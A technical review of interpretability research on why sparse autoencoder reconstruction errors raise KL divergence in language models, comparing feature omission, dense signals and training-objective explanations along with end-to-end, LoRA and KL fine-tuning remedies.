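A useful control would swap errors between tokens. Researchers could take the SAE's error from one token, rescale it to the length of the error at another, and patch it in there. The swapped errors would have almost the same spread over directions as the originals, but no connection to their new tokens. If they raised KL divergence as much as the originals did, the spread would be enough to explain the KL gap. If the originals raised it more, a likely reason would be that each one removes something the model was using at that token.

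## The view that the SAE leaves out part of what the model represents

If SAE errors distort predictions by removing something the model was using, the SAE probably has no way to represent it. A reader commenting on *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* suggested that an SAE may find only some of the model's features, so its reconstructions lack the rest entirely, whereas a random error removes no particular feature and has little effect on the model. Gurnee agreed that something like this was probably happening, and suspected that the cause was either the L1 penalty or a lack of capacity.

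This view would explain why the damage varies so much between tokens, since only some tokens would involve a missing feature. It would also explain why the same tokens tend to have a large KL gap at several layers, if separately trained SAEs miss similar features. But an SAE can leave something out in several ways, and not all of them cause reconstruction errors.

### How an SAE comes to drop features

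As in the earlier example, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ shrinks a latent by $\lambda/2$, so a feature smaller than that disappears. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and a token has 20 perpendicular features of size 0.9. The SAE drops all of them, leaving an error of length $\sqrt{20 \times 0.81} \approx 4$. A random error of that length in 768 dimensions would typically extend only about 0.15 units along each of the 20 feature directions, but the SAE's error extends 0.9 units along each.

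Gurnee's main example of content that an SAE might drop is position. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark the token's place in the text, and the matrix of these vectors has a rank of about 20. Gurnee reasoned that an SAE therefore needs 20 active latents just to reconstruct position. Bloom's SAEs average 12 active latents per token at layer 0 and 26 at layer 3, so position would take up most or all of them.

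The number 20 isn't a strict minimum, though. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has room for a separate latent for each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions, and the SAE could activate one at a time. Frequent activation also isn't a disadvantage in itself, because a latent that is active twice as often incurs twice the penalty but also removes twice as much squared error. The penalty discourages the SAE from representing features that are small when active, so a dense signal is at risk mainly when it consists of many small components.

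Features that occur together cause a different problem, which researchers call absorption. A text about Central Park is also about New York City, New York State and the United States. If these are four perpendicular features of size 1, four separate latents reconstruct them with a total activation of 4. A single latent pointing along their sum needs an activation of only 2, and the reconstruction is exact either way. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latent, and the latent for New York City stays inactive even though the text is about New York City.

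The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S is inactive on the word "short", and a latent for that particular word activates instead. Absorption misleads people who read the latents, but it needn't cause any KL divergence, because the reconstruction can stay exact. Hedging does cause reconstruction errors. When a dictionary has too few latents, the SAE merges correlated features into one latent, so the reconstruction of a text about Texas might include part of the feature for New York.

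Some features don't fit on a single line. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with latents that each handle a small arc. With one latent active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave about 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5% and 16 leave 1.3%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on a circle like this and found that covering it with more latents could keep lowering the loss slightly. In an SAE trained on a language model, those latents would be unavailable for other features.

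Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that real SAEs mix two strategies. Some latents jointly span the space containing the curve, and others each cover a small region of the curve. They call the resulting fragmentation "dilution". It makes the feature hard to recognise, but the reconstruction can still be good, because two neighbouring latents can exactly reproduce any point on the arc between them.

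Finally, the dictionary may be too small. A feature of size 10 that occurs on one token in a million adds 0.0001 to the average squared error if the SAE ignores it. A feature of size 0.1 that occurs on 5% of tokens adds 0.0005, so learning the smaller feature reduces the average error more. But the reconstruction of the rare token then has an error of length 10 along the missing feature. This may be why an SAE with a low average error still fails badly on particular tokens.

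### What it means to call an SAE overfit

Overfitting usually means that a model learns quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. Here it means that an SAE fits its training objective, reconstruction and sparsity, at the expense of what the language model uses. Such an SAE can score as well on new text as on its training text.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this in a toy model with known features. The researchers built an SAE whose latents match those features exactly and compared it with trained SAEs that had too few active latents. The trained SAEs had lower squared error, even though their latents mixed several features together and barely resembled the true features. Choosing between the SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

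More data wouldn't help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues used points from two overlapping clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two true features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. The researchers built the random dictionary without looking at the sample, so its lower loss can't come from memorisation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse but generally fail otherwise, because reconstructing the activation is a different task from reconstructing the features behind it.

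Several other problems can look similar:

| Problem | What goes wrong | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | The SAE memorises its training activations | Reconstruction is worse on new text from the same source |
| Domain mismatch | The SAE has seen little text of this kind | Reconstruction is worse only on text from other sources |
| Undertraining | Training stopped too early | Squared error is still falling when training stops |
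| Overfitting to the objective | The SAE gains on its loss by dropping or merging features | Scores are good on new text, but features the model uses are missing |

There is little evidence that ordinary overfitting causes the KL gap, and a rough count makes it unlikely. Each of Bloom's SAEs has about 38 million weights and was trained on 300 million activations of 768 numbers each, or about 6,000 numbers per weight. Researchers also commonly test SAEs on unseen text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, trains on 90% of a web-text dataset and evaluates on the other 10%. To measure overfitting, though, researchers would have to report scores on both the training text and the unseen text, ideally with the KL gap for each.

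The evidence for domain mismatch is better. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs raised the loss most on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than Gemma Scope SAEs did, and that less of the error was structure an SAE could have learned. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained SAEs for GPT-2, two Llama models and Gemma 2B on several datasets, then measured each SAE's explained variance and change in loss on the other datasets. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that TopK SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar kinds of images well. These experiments are useful for choosing training data, but they didn't compare SAE errors with random errors of the same size, so they can't show whether unfamiliar text widens the KL gap.

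Nobody seems to have published a test of Gurnee's suggestion that the SAEs were undertrained. If they were, more training should close the KL gap, but if they were overfitting to their objective, the gap could stay the same or even grow while the training loss falls.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Gao and colleagues found that squared error falls as SAEs get wider but seems to approach a floor above zero. They speculated that activations contain something denser than SAE latents can capture. Engels and colleagues looked for missing content in the errors by testing how much of the error linear regression could predict from the original activation.

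They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens. They left out the first 200 positions, where reconstruction is easier. This gave about 247,000 activations, of which 150,000 served to fit the regressions and the rest to test them. If $r = x - \text{SAE}(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the two main regressions are

$$\|r\|^2 \approx a^\top x + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \approx Bx + b$$

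One regression predicted the squared length of the error, a single number, and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The other predicted the whole error vector and explained 15% to 72% of its variance.

A simple case shows why missing features would make the error predictable. Suppose the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly except one feature, whose direction $u$ has length one and is perpendicular to all the other features. The error is then $r = (u^\top x)\,u$, which is a linear function of the activation $x$, so the second regression recovers it exactly. Now suppose many features are missing, and each has a fixed size $s_i$ when active and a unit direction $y_i$ perpendicular to all the other features. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missing features that are active. If $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$, then $a^\top x$ equals this sum exactly, because each active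 missing feature contributes $s_i \times s_i$.

The error can be linearly predictable even if no features are missing. If the SAE shrank every activation $x$ by 10%, the error would be $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable from $x$. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage and found that the predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, where pure shrinkage would give 1.

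The figures for the error vector are also easy to misread, because they are unweighted averages over coordinates whose variances can differ. Suppose an error has two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the regression explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average is 50%, but the regression explains only 10.9 of the total variance of 101, or about 11%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the paper's informal summary, that about half of the error vector is predictable, may therefore not hold for total variance.

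### The linear and nonlinear parts

The regression splits each error into a linear part, $Bx + b$, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. Adding the linear part to the reconstruction and recomputing the FVU gives the nonlinear FVU, the share of the activations' variance that neither the SAE nor the regression explains.

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. An SAE that learns only the most common features then makes an error with three sources:

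$$r = \text{absent features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}$$

Introduced error comes from features the SAE learned but reconstructs imperfectly, for example with the wrong size or direction. Under this account, the linear part should consist mostly of absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error. The name "nonlinear" is a little misleading, because a curved or otherwise nonlinear feature of the language model would belong to the dense component, and some of it could end up in the linear part.

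The researchers tested this on artificial activations whose contents they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were original activations and passed them through the SAE again. Noise added to the input to imitate the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the estimated amount of dense component. Noise added to the output correlated at 0.90 with the estimated introduced error. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on structure that real activations may not share with the artificial ones.

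In the middle layers of the Gemma models, making the SAE wider at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear FVU roughly constant. This is consistent with wider SAEs learning some of the missing features but still introducing their own errors. In other layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as width increased.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for total FVU at width $M$ is $0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$. It gives an FVU of about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million, so multiplying the width by 64 removes less than a third of the error. The curve approaches a floor of 0.186 as the width grows, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the widest SAE anyone trained, and a different training method might have a lower one.

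Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicted most of the variation in a larger SAE's squared error. This supports the omission view because it suggests that some contexts contain something that SAEs of this kind have trouble representing at any practical width.

Engels and colleagues kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with an optimisation procedure that chooses latents for each activation separately. This lowered total FVU by only 3 to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear FVU. So if the SAE introduces the nonlinear part of the error, most of that part doesn't come from a weak encoder.

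### Which part does the damage

To compare the linear and nonlinear errors directly, the researchers then took one Gemma 2 9B SAE for which the two were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each.

| Test | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| FVU of a new SAE trained on it | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Interpretability of the new latents | About 5 percentage points higher | Lower |
| Predictability of its squared length | Higher | Lower |
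| Change with SAE width at fixed L0, middle layers | Shrinks | Roughly constant |
| Share of the added loss | Proportional to its size, or slightly more | Proportional to its size |

The last row comes from a patching experiment on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would predict.

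This result counts against a strong version of the omission view. If absent features caused nearly all the damage and the rest of the error were harmless, restoring the linear part should have recovered almost all of the loss, and restoring the nonlinear part almost none. The result also counts against attributing the damage to the introduced error alone, because neither part explains it by itself.

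The experiment didn't include random errors, so it doesn't show whether either part contributes to the KL gap. Adding random errors of the same length as each part would settle this and seems easy to do. The conclusion about absent features also holds only to the extent that the linear part contains them.

### Dense signals that SAEs do find

Later work supports Gurnee's idea that activations contain dense signals, but shows that SAEs don't drop all of them. Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect,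 and training for longer didn't eliminate the dense latents. They therefore seem to reflect something in the residual stream, and not an accident of training as researchers had suspected.

Many of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track a token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others respond to parts of speech, or raise the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.

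One pair of latents at layer 25 closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Removing one latent's direction lowered the entropy, mostly through the normalisation step. An SAE that reconstructs such a direction badly could make the model more or less confident on many tokens. This would raise the KL divergence even where the ranking of the tokens stayed the same.

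Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Still, their results are a reason not to suppress dense latents during training just to make the dictionary look cleaner, since this may remove signals that the model uses. Gao and colleagues found a drawback to allowing more active latents. When they allowed 512 at once in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, many latents became dense and noticeably harder to interpret.

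### When one direction hides the rest

In some models, a single dense direction accounts for nearly all the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the direction of greatest variance accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

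If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{FVU outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance has an FVU of 0.004, but its FVU outside the dominant direction is about $0.004/0.03 \approx 0.13$. The most extreme case was Qwen 2.5 7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has left little out.

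As a remedy, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the remainder, and then added the direction back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, these SAEs raised the model's loss by up to 44% less than ordinary SAEs did. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested.

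This is some of the most direct support for Gurnee's hypothesis about dense features, because giving one dense signal its own channel made the SAE less damaging. But the study doesn't compare SAE errors with random ones, so we can't tell whether the KL gap between them narrowed.

### What the errors carry in a grammar task

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report of preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, gives the most detailed account of what SAE errors contain. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses verb forms in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls", not "assistants". They ran the model with an SAE at every layer and kept the reconstruction errors as separate terms, so that they could edit the errors without editing the latents.

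They scored performance by how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form. A score of 1 matches the original model, and a score of 0 matches the model with every latent and error set to its average value. When they replaced the last token's residual-stream errors with their averages in all but the last two layers, the score fell to 0.13. They then restored the original values of about 25 latents per layer in layers 18 and 19, and the score rose to roughly 0.75–0.9. So the errors in earlier layers appear to carry information the model needs to compute a small set of later features, including one for plural subjects.

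The researchers favour the explanation that the model builds these features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer doesn't detect the unfinished versions. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The researchers find this less satisfying, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss a feature involved in something as common as verb agreement.

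When the researchers moved the error terms from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, the model shifted towards the other verb form. That is hard to explain unless the errors contain some information about the subject. A commenter suggested that the errors may only keep the activation in the range that later layers can handle, but that would not easily explain the shift.

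The experiment covered one task in one model, and the researchers kept only the sentences on which the model was confident, about a third of the total. The same commenter suggested repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If the linear part carries the information, the missing content might be a signal that spans several dimensions but has little variance. Learning it would use up several latents and hardly reduce the squared error, so training would push an SAE only weakly to learn it, however much the model's predictions depend on it.

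## The view that the training objective is at fault

No SAE can reconstruct everything, and the training loss determines what it leaves out. Squared error counts all directions equally, so minimizing it leads an SAE to use its latents for high-variance signals and drop low-variance ones, regardless of how much the model's predictions depend on each. If this causes the distortion, researchers should train SAEs to preserve the model's output instead.

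Suppose an SAE can use one more latent on some token, and its reconstruction is still missing two perpendicular features. Feature A has size 10 and lies along a direction that hardly affects the predictions, with a sensitivity $g$ of 0.0001 in the quadratic formula. Feature B has size 2 and a sensitivity of 0.05. Leaving out A adds 100 to the squared error and $\tfrac12 \times 0.0001 \times 100 = 0.005$ nats to the KL divergence. Leaving out B adds 4 to the squared error and 0.1 nats to the KL divergence. Training on squared error therefore favours using the latent for A, which leaves 0.1 nats of KL divergence, 20 times as much as using it for B.

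### Where squared error spends latents

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a case like this in GPT-2 small. Just before layer 10, the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly that of the huge activations at the first position of a text. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along this direction at all other positions with the component from an unrelated text, the KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, lower than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance.

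An SAE trained on squared error still reproduced this component faithfully. It also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction, compared with two in an SAE trained on the output. The output-trained SAE's reconstruction of the component had a correlation of 0.996 with the original at the first position, but only 0.262 elsewhere. This is a clear example of wasted capacity, but the 593 latents are only about 2% of those the first SAE used, so this direction can't account for much of the problem by itself.

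The same researchers compared the two kinds of SAE at layer 6. The one trained on squared error had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", while the output-trained SAE had latents for "by" or "from" in general. But one group of latents, which mostly responds to the marker between documents and to line breaks, contained 48 from the output-trained SAE and two from the other.

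Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested how well the length of an error predicts its effect. They added isotropic noise to activations and found only a weak correlation between its length and the change in the model's loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the noise's direction. This range overstates how much direction matters, because the loss on the actual next token can go up or down. Some directions will therefore have almost no effect by chance, and comparing other directions with them gives a very large ratio.

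A more recent experiment suggests that size is a decent guide, though not the best one. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured the KL divergence after switching off individual latents of an SAE for Pythia-410M, in 303 cases. The quadratic formula, $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for activation size, which takes no account of the output. But switching off one latent is a smaller and simpler change than the whole error of a reconstruction.

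### Training an SAE on the output

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, which they call end-to-end training. Each training step runs the model without the SAE to get the original probabilities $P$, and with the SAE's reconstruction patched in to get $Q$. The loss is the KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ plus a sparsity penalty. The researchers then work backwards through the remaining layers to find how each SAE weight affects this loss, and adjust only the SAE's weights.

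The simplest version of the loss has no term for the distance between $x$ and SAE($x$):

$$\text{KL}(Q, P) + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

A second version also asks the patched model to have the right activations in later layers. If the SAE sits at layer $\ell$ of a model with $N$ layers, and $a_k$ and $\hat{a}_k$ are the original and patched activations at layer $k$, the loss is

$$\text{KL}(Q, P) + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1}\|\hat{a}_k - a_k\|_2^2$$

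The sum starts after the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still discard content that later layers don't use, as long as removing it doesn't change their activations much.

The researchers trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small's residual stream, using 46,080 latents per SAE and about 410 million tokens of web text. The table shows delta loss in nats for SAEs with similar sparsity, and L0 in brackets.

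| Patched before | Squared error | KL only | KL and later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| Layer 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| Layer 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 6, the ordinary SAE increases perplexity by 26% and the KL-only SAE by 10%. Alternatively, the KL-only SAE can match the ordinary SAE's delta loss of about 0.145 nats with 28 active latents per token instead of 69. When L0 was between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE had less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's delta loss.

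That figure comes from layer 6. The advantage is smaller at layer 10, where the end-to-end SAEs in the table do 65% to 71% as much damage as the ordinary one. This roughly fits Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's sensitivity is spread over more directions near the end of the model, which should make squared error a better guide to the output there. However, three layers aren't enough to establish the pattern.

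End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, so the ordinary SAEs might have caught up with more training or more latents. Braun and colleagues tried doubling the training text and, separately, enlarging the dictionary by two thirds. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between sparsity and loss. The results also weaken Gurnee's suggestion that the SAEs were undertrained, although Braun and colleagues measured delta loss and not the KL gap.

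### Reaching the same output by a different route

The KL-only loss is the same for any two reconstructions that lead to the same predictions. Since GPT-2's predictions are insensitive to most directions, a great many reconstructions have a low loss. One of them might contain a latent that affects the predictions through a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose, or doesn't use at all.

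The reconstructions did differ greatly from the original activations. At layer 6, excluding the first position, they averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. This is probably because shorter reconstructions need smaller latents, which reduces the L1 penalty, while layer normalisation removes most of the effect on the predictions. At 31% of the normal length, though, the next layer's contribution is about three times as large as usual relative to the reconstruction.

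Correcting the length of the KL-only SAE's reconstructions brought them much closer to the originals, but their directions were still less accurate than the ordinary SAE's. Activations in every later layer also stayed further from their original values than with the ordinary SAE. The patched model therefore reaches nearly the right predictions through different intermediate states. KL-only SAEs trained from different random starting points also learn quite different latents.

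Matching the later activations largely fixes this. In the later layers, the SAE trained this way had errors extremely similar to those of the ordinary SAE, and it kept most of the gain in loss (see the table). At layer 2 it did slightly better than the KL-only SAE, with slightly fewer active latents. Similarly, Karvonen later found that when fine-tuning a finished SAE, adding squared error to the KL loss made virtually no difference to the model's loss, but leaving it out made the reconstructions significantly worse. Apparently some reconstructions both keep the model's loss low and match its activations, but KL-only training doesn't reward matching the activations.

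Later work on transcoders extends this concern. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few active latents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check for models in which transcoders replace every MLP. Researchers can give each transcoder the original model's activations, give it activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders, or test it with all other layers intact. If the transcoders copy the MLPs faithfully, these three tests should give similar results.

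*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds a similar requirement into the training loss. The researchers feed activations from the original model into the remaining layers of the replacement model, and activations from the replacement into the remaining layers of the original, and penalise the KL divergence in both cases. A replacement that reaches the right output through very different intermediate activations should do badly on this loss, because the original layers would not be able to use those activations.

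### Adapting the model to the SAE

End-to-end training adjusts the SAE to suit the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse and adjusted the model to suit an existing SAE. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + ABx$$

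If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, so the update contains only 64,000 trainable numbers. Chen and colleagues trained these updates to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE patched in.

For the Gemma Scope SAEs, they adapted only the layers after the SAE, since changing earlier layers could change how many latents become active. After 15 million tokens, delta loss had fallen by 30–55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The improvement was larger for narrower SAEs and for larger models, perhaps because these had more loss to recover. However, loss increased on 37% of tokens.

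LoRA is much faster than end-to-end training. With a TopK SAE in Gemma 2 2B, it reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. The comparison probably overstates LoRA's advantage somewhat, because the researchers didn't tune the learning rate of the end-to-end SAEs. In Llama 3.2 1B, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than LoRA did.

Adaptation helps most when several SAEs are in the model at once. Patching seven into Llama 3.1 8B gave a loss of 7.83 nats, which adaptation reduced to 2.78. But a researcher who wants to explain the original model now has an SAE that works well in a slightly different one. Chen and colleagues reply that the adapted model with the SAE behaves more like the original model than the original model with the SAE patched in does. They also found that its later activations were slightly closer to the original ones,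 so the adapted layers don't seem to reach the predictions by a different computation.

These experiments are also relevant to the omission view. In those where only the later layers changed, adaptation left the SAE's reconstructions exactly the same, so it added no missing information to them. The 30% to 55% of the damage that disappeared therefore can't have come from irretrievably lost content. Either the reconstructions still contained the content in a form that the original layers couldn't use correctly, or the adapted layers could infer it from something else. For example, they might restore a missing feature from another that always accompanies it.

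The adapters were still improving when training stopped, and higher ranks reliably gave lower losses, so the remaining 45% to 70% is not necessarily lost information.

### Adding KL divergence at the end of training

Karvonen proposed a repair that leaves the language model alone. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, and then trains on squared error and KL divergence together for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. The loss in this final stage is

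$$\tfrac12\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

where MSE is the squared error and the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The factor $\alpha$ is there because the two losses have very different scales. In these experiments the squared error was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, so a fixed weight would need tuning each time.

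Recomputing $\alpha$ for every batch makes $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ equal to the squared error, so the total stays at the scale of the original loss. A sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training then keeps roughly its old strength. During the update, $\alpha$ has to count as a constant. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out of the formula and the SAE would learn nothing from it. With $\alpha$ constant, the gradient is

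$$\tfrac12\Big(\nabla\text{MSE} + \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}\,\nabla\text{KL}\Big) = \frac{\text{MSE}}{2}\,\nabla\big(\ln\text{MSE} + \ln\text{KL}\big)$$

In other words, reducing the KL divergence by 1% is worth as much as reducing the squared error by 1%.

Karvonen tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The Gemma tests used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, of which 20, 40, 80 or 160 were active, and the Pythia test used about 16,000 latents with 80 active. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens in total. Fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original and patched models, and usually matched or beat training on both losses from the start. It also did slightly better than adapting every layer of the language model with LoRA, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

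The exception was the sparsest SAE, with 20 active latents, where fine-tuning did worse than full end-to-end training and hadn't finished converging. For the least sparse SAE, with 160 active latents, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better, although the short fine-tuning stage still helped.

In these tests, fine-tuning took about half as long as full end-to-end training. The saving can be far larger, because ordinary SAE training can save computation in ways that KL training can't. KL training needs a run of the original model, a run of the patched model and a backward pass, which together take about four times as much computation as one run. An ordinary SAE for a middle layer needs only the first half of the model, which halves the computation. Six ordinary SAEs can also share the same stored activations. Together, these factors could make end-to-end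 training require up to 48 times as much computation as ordinary training to obtain activations. Fine-tuning needs this extra computation for only a small part of the training run.

Others have started to use the method. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that it can also improve transcoders. McDougall and colleagues applied it to "a select few" of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, with an extra setting $\beta$ for the importance of the KL term:

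$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}$$

This is Karvonen's loss when $\beta = 1$ and plain squared error when $\beta = 0$. When $\beta = 2$, a 1% reduction in KL divergence counts twice as much as a 1% reduction in squared error. The technical paper gives no separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs, so it provides no evidence of how well the fine-tuning works. But only a few of the SAEs in this large public release were fine-tuned, which suggests that training on the output is still uncommon.

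### Weighting errors by their effect

One could weight the errors by how much they are likely to affect the model's predictions, instead of running the rest of the model on every reconstruction. Under the quadratic formula, this means replacing $\|e\|^2$ with $e^\top G e$. This should work well for small errors, but $G$ is different at every token and takes a lot of computation to obtain in full. The weighted loss would also share the weakness of the KL-only loss, since errors in directions with a sensitivity near zero would add almost nothing to it.

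Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients into the SAE's loss tended to be unstable and expensive, so they used gradients only to choose which latents are active. Their SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values of

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i^\top \nabla_x L|\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's value for latent $i$, $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. A latent gets priority if switching it off would change the loss a lot. The SAE still trains on squared error, but it has to reconstruct activations from latents that matter to the output.

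At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs had about the same squared error as ordinary TopK SAEs and increased the loss slightly less. With 32 latents active at a time, 34% of the dictionary was dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. However, the gradient in the formula depends on the actual next token, so the choice of active latents can reflect a token that the language model hasn't seen yet. This makes the small improvement in loss hard to interpret.

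More recent papers use the language model's output more often to evaluate SAEs than to train them. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses a geometry derived from the model's predictions to analyse how SAEs scale, but still scores reconstructions by normalised squared error. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures a latent's importance by how much the KL divergence rises when that latent is removed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training loss to preserve what linear readouts can recover from an activation, but its guarantee covers readouts refitted to the reconstructions, not the model's own frozen layers.

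### Testing the diagnosis

Training on KL divergence would probably reduce KL divergence whatever caused the distortion, so the fact that it does is only weak evidence that the training objective is at fault. How the different repairs succeed is more informative.

Karvonen found that a low-rank linear correction to the SAE's output and a small extra network each achieved roughly 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE. They added very little when applied after fine-tuning. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

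The overlap doesn't show this by itself. Suppose the active latents contain only enough information to undo half the damage. Any good repair would get close to that limit, and adding a second one would help little, even if the errors were very complicated.

Stronger evidence is that a small update can bring much of the benefit of a large one. Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE with rank-2 LoRA and got more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. In the decoder, such an update can only shift the latents' directions within the same two dimensions, out of 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. In the encoder, it can only adjust the latents using two numbers computed from the activation. An update this small can't add thousands of missing features to an SAE. Chen and colleagues found a similar hint when they adapted the model instead of the SAE. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement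 from adapting all the later layers.

Karvonen doesn't identify what the rank-2 update corrects. It is unlikely to be shrinkage, because the SAE was a TopK SAE. It would fit better if the SAE reconstructed a single important direction badly. Delisle and Tan handled one dominant direction separately and reduced the added loss by up to 44%, about as much as KL fine-tuning did. Comparing that direction with the two dimensions of the rank-2 update would be an easy test.

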